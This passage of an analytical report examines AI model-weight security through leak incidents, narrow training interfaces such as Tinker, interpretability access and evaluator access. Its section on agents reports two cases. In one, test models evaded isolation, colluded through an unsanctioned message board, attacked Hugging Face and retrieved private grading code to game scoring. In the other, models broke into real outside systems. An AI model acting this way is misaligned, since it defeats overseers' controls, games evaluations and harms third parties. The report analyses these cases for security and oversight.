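*Closing the AI Security Gap* counts three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 as signs of a low security baseline. In March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company planned to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. In April, the contractors began using Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day the company launched a programme to give the model to selected organisations.

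None of these lapses exposed weights. They show carelessness about publishing settings and contractors' access. That is a reason to suspect similar carelessness with the systems that hold weights, but it isn't proof.

### AI agents on research computers

The incidents of summer 2026 came closest to the kind of breach that RAND's interfaces are meant to contain, and the intruders were the companies' own models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The company wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. No one had told them to target Hugging Face.

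METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents built on the work of others on July 19 to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

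The publicly described targets did not include weights. But an agent that can run commands on a research computer can read whatever that computer's account can read, and a training account normally has access to checkpoints. OpenAI has not said whether the affected machines had such access. If they did, the weights were protected only because the agents did not try to take them.

With a narrow interface, the research computers could have reached the model only through certified functions, so the agents could have used it but not copied it. They could still have taken the grading code, which is as small as Ding's documents. The gateway would also have become a target for the agents, which had just shown they could find ways out of an environment designed to hold them.

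RAND's quotas rely on a company having tens of researchers who are unlikely to conspire, so they are weaker against large numbers of agents. If 700 cooperating agents each had a quota of 1 GB a month, together they could take out a 250 GB copy of a 1 TB model in about 11 days. A cap on total output therefore matters even more for agents than for people.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this. That spring, it told the Future of Life Institute that a model inclined to copy itself out or sabotage research "could plausibly succeed" once it was good enough at hacking. It also described a monitoring system that covered all its standard internal coding agents, but that system may not have covered the July agents because they were taking part in hacking tests.

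Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9. In hacking tests, its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

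These models reached outside their test environments and did not look for weights, so restrictions on outgoing connections would have helped but a narrow interface would not. But both companies had wrongly believed that their test environments were isolated. Controls that depend on isolation, including RAND's interface C, are only as reliable as the company's checks that the isolation is real.

### The incidents compared

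| Incident | What people or agents took or reached | Raw weight access | Effect a narrow interface would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and image-model weights | Yes, after a break-in | Probably protected the weights |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights of four models | Yes, given to researchers | Prevented the leak, but also much of the research Meta wanted |
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | None reported | None |
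| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents about chips and infrastructure | No | None |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an old model | Yes, given to a customer | Possibly prevented it, with a sealed device |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Documents and source code | Not the main accusation | None |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model for about two weeks | No | The API already kept the weights out of reach |
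| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Research computers, test settings and grading code | None reported | Limited the worst outcome |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | Outside companies' systems | None reported | None |

In every case where weights leaked, someone outside the company held a full copy or an intruder found one stored with less protected material. In the cases with only a usable interface, the weights did not leak. This fits the argument for narrow interfaces, but there are very few cases and the two groups differ in other ways. NovelAI was a small company, and Meta and Mistral gave their weights to outsiders on trust, so none of these cases resembles a researcher stealing a closed flagship model from a company that guards it.

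### How much an incomplete record can show

No theft of a leading company's closed flagship weights has become public. That is less reassuring if a thief would have kept the weights for private use rather than released them.

An employee who believes that AI should be open to everyone would publish the files, and people would notice. The clean record is therefore evidence about this kind of leak. Suppose five companies each gave 300 people raw weight access for three years, a total of 4,500 person-years. If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of publishing a model, the chance of seeing no such leak would be only about 1%. If these guessed head counts are roughly right, the yearly chance is probably below 0.1%. Nevo's illustrative figure of 98% confidence in each employee is far too pessimistic for leaks of this kind.

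A spy who copied model weights would keep the theft secret. Many of RAND's national security interviewees knew of top-level state attacks, most of which had stayed secret. If only one in ten thefts came to light, there would be a 73% chance that none of three thefts became known, and a 59% chance that none of five did. The absence of a known theft is therefore very weak evidence that there haven't been a few secret ones.

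The record is also skewed towards incidents that become visible outside the company. The public heard about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the files were public, and about the Google case because prosecutors brought charges. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet for more than a year. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the first public notice of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack. OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, the company might not have had to explain anything.

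Detection has a similar bias. A company finds the thefts that its logs can show, so companies with the worst logging find the fewest. A company that starts to monitor its staff closely may report more incidents than before, even if its security has improved. Counting incidents is therefore a bad way to compare companies, and it would penalise Anthropic for disclosing more than most of its rivals.

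## Whether research can be done through a narrow interface

If researchers can't do their jobs through an interface, a company will grant exceptions until most of them can read the weights again. RAND's experts disagreed about how much an interface would hinder research. Anthropic has been measuring the productivity lost in its prototype isolated environments but hasn't published figures. Companies that sell training as a service provide better public evidence, because their customers do research on models without needing to handle the files.

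### Fine-tuning through four functions

In October 2025 the start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models remotely. VentureBeat reported that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, had founded the company earlier that year. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explained in its post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that Tinker differs from earlier services in letting customers write the training algorithm themselves. With earlier services, such as OpenAI's, customers uploaded training data and the company trained the model with its own algorithm.

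Their programs call four functions, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026):

- *sample* generates text from the model.
- *forward_backward* runs training examples through the model and computes the gradients.
- *optim_step* uses the gradients to update the weights.
- *save_state* stores the state of the training run.

To train a model on chemistry papers, a researcher would call *forward_backward* and *optim_step* for each batch of text, then call *sample* to check whether the model has improved at planning syntheses. For reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, she would call *sample* first, score the answers on her own computer, and send them back with their scores to the company's computers, which hold the model throughout.

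Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of Tinker's documentation, lists five built-in loss functions and an option for custom ones. The customer's code runs on the customer's side, so a custom loss function can't read the weights, as RAND worried a user-supplied one could.

Ready-made losses also reduce how much data leaves the server, because a server that calculates the loss itself needs to return little more than one score per token. At 4 bytes a score, a run over 36 million tokens sends out 144 MB, compared with 1 TB in RAND's sketch of interface A, where the researcher calculates the loss.

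Tinker uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix, which holds 49 million numbers, it can train one matrix of 7,000 by 32 and another of 32 by 7,000, which together hold 448,000. Thinking Machines uses LoRA to run many customers' training on the same computers. The method also suits a company worried about theft, because each researcher's changes form a small separate file that is of little use without the base model. But some experiments have to change all the weights. *OpenTinker* (2026), a research system that similarly separates the user's code from the server, supports both kinds of training.

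Tinker shows that people can work through such an interface, but it is much weaker evidence about security, because most of its models are open and anyone can download them. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes an exception. On November 5, 2026, the company let outsiders fine-tune its own new 594-billion-weight model while the weights were still closed. It planned to publish them the following week, after external safety testing. Customers have therefore trained a large closed model through a narrow interface, though thieves had little reason to steal weights that were soon to be public.

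### How much research could move

Shlegeris guessed that 90% of the researchers at frontier companies who fine-tune models use scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. He argued that most of these companies' machine-learning research on dangerous models, perhaps the vast majority, could go through a service like Tinker instead. He defined dangerous models as those more capable than any available at the time. Researchers were already happy to query models through a central server instead of running their own copies, and he thought Tinker was flexible enough that they would choose it even if they could still access the weights.

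Shlegeris called the 90% an informed guess and gave no count to support it. He doesn't work at a frontier company, and he admitted in the same post that many company staff had known of a design as good as Tinker's when he had not. That makes it more likely that some of them were already using one and that the true share was below 90%. Redwood had also received early access to Tinker in exchange for reporting bugs and letting its name be used in the launch announcement, which is a small reason to discount its enthusiasm.

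A year later, Thinking Machines wrote that it had launched Tinker to give everyone "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". Murati's background makes this believable, though it is also advertising. Even if it is true, a company may have built an internal training service because it saves work, and still let the people who use it open the checkpoints behind it. Anthropic's February 2026 list of possible projects included a pilot of doing all its research and training through APIs, which suggests that at least one large developer was in roughly that position.

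Experience in 2026 mostly supports the claim that such services are flexible enough. Tinker began with 14 models and has since added more than 20, with between 4 billion and a trillion weights, so the approach works at roughly the scale of the models a company would want to protect. Tinker also comes with recipes for methods that Thinking Machines did not invent. One, developed at MIT, uses expert demonstrations to guide a model as it learns from its own responses. Thinking Machines reports that a 7-billion-weight model trained this way used tools with 70.6% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The forecasting company Mantic, which has used Tinker since its launch, wanted to know whether models fine-tuned for forecasting could improve on the general-purpose models that had done best in tournaments, and described its work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World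 Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

AI agents can do this work too. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improves small language models and runs the whole training loop through Tinker. Its training function returns a short reference to the new weights, which the agent passes to another function to test them. An agent that works this way has only a name for the checkpoint and can't copy the file, unlike an agent running under a researcher's own account.

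Thinking Machines has competitors, including Together AI, whose *Together Post-Training* advertises the same arrangement. The customer writes the training loop and Together runs the machines. A company that wants an internal service therefore has several designs to copy.

Shlegeris was less sure about efficiency. Each training step needs a couple of round trips over the network, and a general service can't be tuned to one experiment as closely as a researcher's own script. But a service can combine small jobs from many users into one batch, which keeps the chips busy. The network delay should be a minor problem inside a company, since a message crosses a data centre in around a millisecond and a training step on a large model can take seconds. The loss of fine control probably reduces efficiency more. Shlegeris expected it to matter more as AI systems take over research, because companies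 would then put more labour into getting the most from their chips. Thinking Machines has cut Tinker's prices as its software improved, but this doesn't show how the service compares with running the same experiment directly.

A fine-tuning service also doesn't help the engineers who keep a pretraining run going, and it is of little use to people who study a model's internal workings. Shlegeris considered people who study model internals the main exception. He thought that moving everyone else to an interface would still be a big improvement even if 10% of researchers kept direct access, because security staff could concentrate on those few. Whether 10% is few enough depends on the size of the company. At a company with 1,000 researchers, it is 100 people, twice the number RAND would allow on an isolated network.

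### Interpretability, the hard case

Much interpretability research studies activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output. One vector of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 20 KB. A researcher might record a million of them, or 20 GB, to train a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for signs of, for example, deception. Researchers commonly use 500 million vectors or more to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the vectors down into a large dictionary of simpler features. 500 million vectors take up 10 TB, five times the size of a 2 TB model.

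Under RAND's suggested output limit of 1 GB a month, she would need 20 months to export the vectors for the probe and more than 800 years to export those for the autoencoder. A company could not safely raise the limit for her, because a limit that lets out 10 TB of activations would also let out five copies of the model. Activations and weights both look like long lists of 16-bit numbers, so a reviewer would struggle to notice weights hidden among activations.

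But she seldom needs the vectors on her own computer. If the analysis runs where the model is hosted, she only has to download the results, most of which are small.

| Work | Raw vectors, if exported | Results, if the analysis runs beside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing which parts of a 100-layer model affect its answer to a text of 1,000 tokens | 2 GB | 200 KB, for one score per layer and token |
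| Training a probe on 1 million vectors | 20 GB | 20 KB, for the finished probe |
| Training a sparse autoencoder with 1 million features on 500 million vectors | 10 TB | 40 GB for the autoencoder, which can stay on the server |

At 1 GB a month, a researcher could export 50,000 finished probes. The autoencoder is too big to export, but she could keep it on the server and query it there.

nnsight, a software library for interpretability, already offers this kind of remote analysis on models that a university group hosts. The researcher writes hooks, short pieces of code that run when the model reaches a chosen point and can read or change the activations there. nnsight converts them into a graph of simple operations and runs the graph on the computer that runs the model. Its engineers reportedly see little risk that someone could smuggle in malicious code, because the permitted operations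 are so simple.

Simple operations can still be dangerous in combination, as the August 2026 extraction attacks on single blocks suggest. A company could let hooks access only the activations from the user's own prompts, never the weights, and limit the output. Running no user code, as Tinker does, would give an attacker fewer options, but it would also rule out most of this research.

RAND noted in 2024 that most existing software was not written for a narrow interface. After rebuilding it, a company would have to keep adding functions as the field changed.

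How many functions the interface would need is uncertain. A researcher who replied to Shlegeris thought that a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models needs only to record and add to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates, perhaps at just one layer. Another said the field had largely stopped rearranging individual attention heads, a kind of component inside the layers, and now worked almost entirely with the residual stream. Both were giving their impressions, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the main techniques would fit.

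Studying the weight matrices themselves requires access to the weights, so that work belongs on an isolated network, where nothing leaves and a researcher can save as many vectors as the disks will hold. Collecting activations wouldn't need a large installation, since a server that processes 10,000 tokens a second would get through 500 million in about 14 hours. The bigger drawback is inconvenience, especially under the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding.

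### What safety researchers have used and asked for

The most systematic study of researchers' needs, Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), predates services like Tinker. It examined how much access outside researchers need to study closed models. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published since 2020, of which 30 came from five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and the other 36 cited those. They recorded how each paper's researchers had accessed the model they studied, then interviewed 12 researchers.

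| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | Open model | API | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Evaluation research relied most on APIs, because evaluators mainly study a model's answers. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, but none of them used an API for it. The low API use partly reflects what companies offered at the time. In 2023 academics could not buy a service that let them fine-tune the best models with their own algorithms. Tinker now provides this service for open models.

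If every alignment, evaluation and robustness paper could now be done through a service like Tinker, and no interpretability paper could, then 41 of the 66 papers (62%) would not need raw weight access. This fits Shlegeris's claim about a majority, but not his suggestion of a vast majority, at least for safety research. The share is probably higher across a whole company, where interpretability is a much smaller part of the work. The sample also shows the access people used, which may be more than they needed. For example, someone at a company who only wanted a model's answers may have loaded the checkpoint because it was available.

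The interviewees were less optimistic about doing interpretability research through an interface. "You'd need everything," one researcher told Bucknall and Trager, though the same person hoped the work might be possible through an API in the future. Others disagreed over whether an interface could hide the weights and still be useful. One thought a researcher could map which parts of a model matter for an answer without seeing the weights. Another objected that any such tool would reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. That is a problem for a company that also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets, though it does not help anyone copy the weights.

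Researchers who need raw weights could use a weaker or open model, and in 2023 most interpretability researchers were already working with very small models. But seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One described telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words, then using the letters in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, while large open models struggled, so it was hard to justify studying how the open models did it. A safety team that wants to understand a new ability in its company's best model has the same problem.

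### Evaluators outside the company

Outside evaluators already test models for dangerous abilities through narrow interfaces, often very narrow ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels. At AL1, or "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. AL2 adds partial views of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3, or "white-box" access, adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function.

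Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually get only shallow access to a model, little technical information, and days instead of weeks to do the work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code of Practice calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The main risk of shallow access is false reassurance. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user might type, so they may never trigger a dangerous ability that the model has. Fine-tuning the model or intervening in its activations can bring out abilities and hidden behaviours that prompting misses.

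Narrowing staff access could limit these evaluators' work even though they don't have the weights. A security team that refuses to certify a function for employees is unlikely to offer it to outsiders. Evaluators also depend on companies' own safety researchers to find problems they can't find themselves, and those researchers may be less able to follow up a suspicion if each new experiment needs a review. Whoever approves the functions would have some control over which questions anyone can ask about a model.

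The counter-argument is that an interface safe enough for distrusted staff would be safe enough for outsiders. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can offer even white-box tools through an API, without the weights leaving their servers. Their list of white-box methods doesn't include reading the weights, so a well-built interface could in principle support every method on it. They acknowledge that access to activations and gradients also makes it easier to work out parts of a model, and that more secure methods, such as protected areas on a chip, need to become more efficient.

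The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, borrowed the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), but its version of AL3 also includes full access to the weights, architecture and training data. No narrow interface could provide that, and only an isolated room would come close. An evaluator and a company could therefore both agree to "AL3" and mean very different things, which is the kind of confusion the RUSI project was meant to end.

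Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops in late 2025, with financial or other support from Google. They rated how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft and tampering. Reading a model's internals scored high for theft, and querying it scored medium, because a rival can train an imitation on the answers. They considered changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, since someone could insert a hidden behaviour or remove safeguards. This risk applies to training services, which protect the weights from copying but let users change a model. Keeping each user's changes in a separate LoRA file reduces the risk, because those changes don't affect the copy that others use.

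The report recommends protected hardware for work with weights, environments that block exports, session logs, and accounts that expire automatically, among other protections. It describes secure access as "the infrastructure that enables" evaluation. Its ratings are expert judgement, and some of the threats are hypothetical, as it acknowledges. It doesn't test whether companies with better controls let evaluators see more.

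*Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers should have access to models as good as those company staff have. A commenter predicted that as companies hire more people they know less well, and use more AI agents, they will want systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. This would require training interfaces that leak little and resist misuse, and letting outsiders use them too would cost relatively little. The commenter thought the added risk could be small if there were, say, a fifth as many outside users as staff.

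This argument is plausible, but it concerns only the cost of sharing. The post ranked other obstacles higher, above all that companies may never release their best models. As of late June 2026, the public couldn't use the most powerful ones at any price. Safeguards were another obstacle. A commenter reported that Apollo had no access to Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research, while OpenAI had let METR evaluate a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. A company can serve either version through the same gateway, so in cases like these evaluators' access depends on what the company, or a government, will allow.
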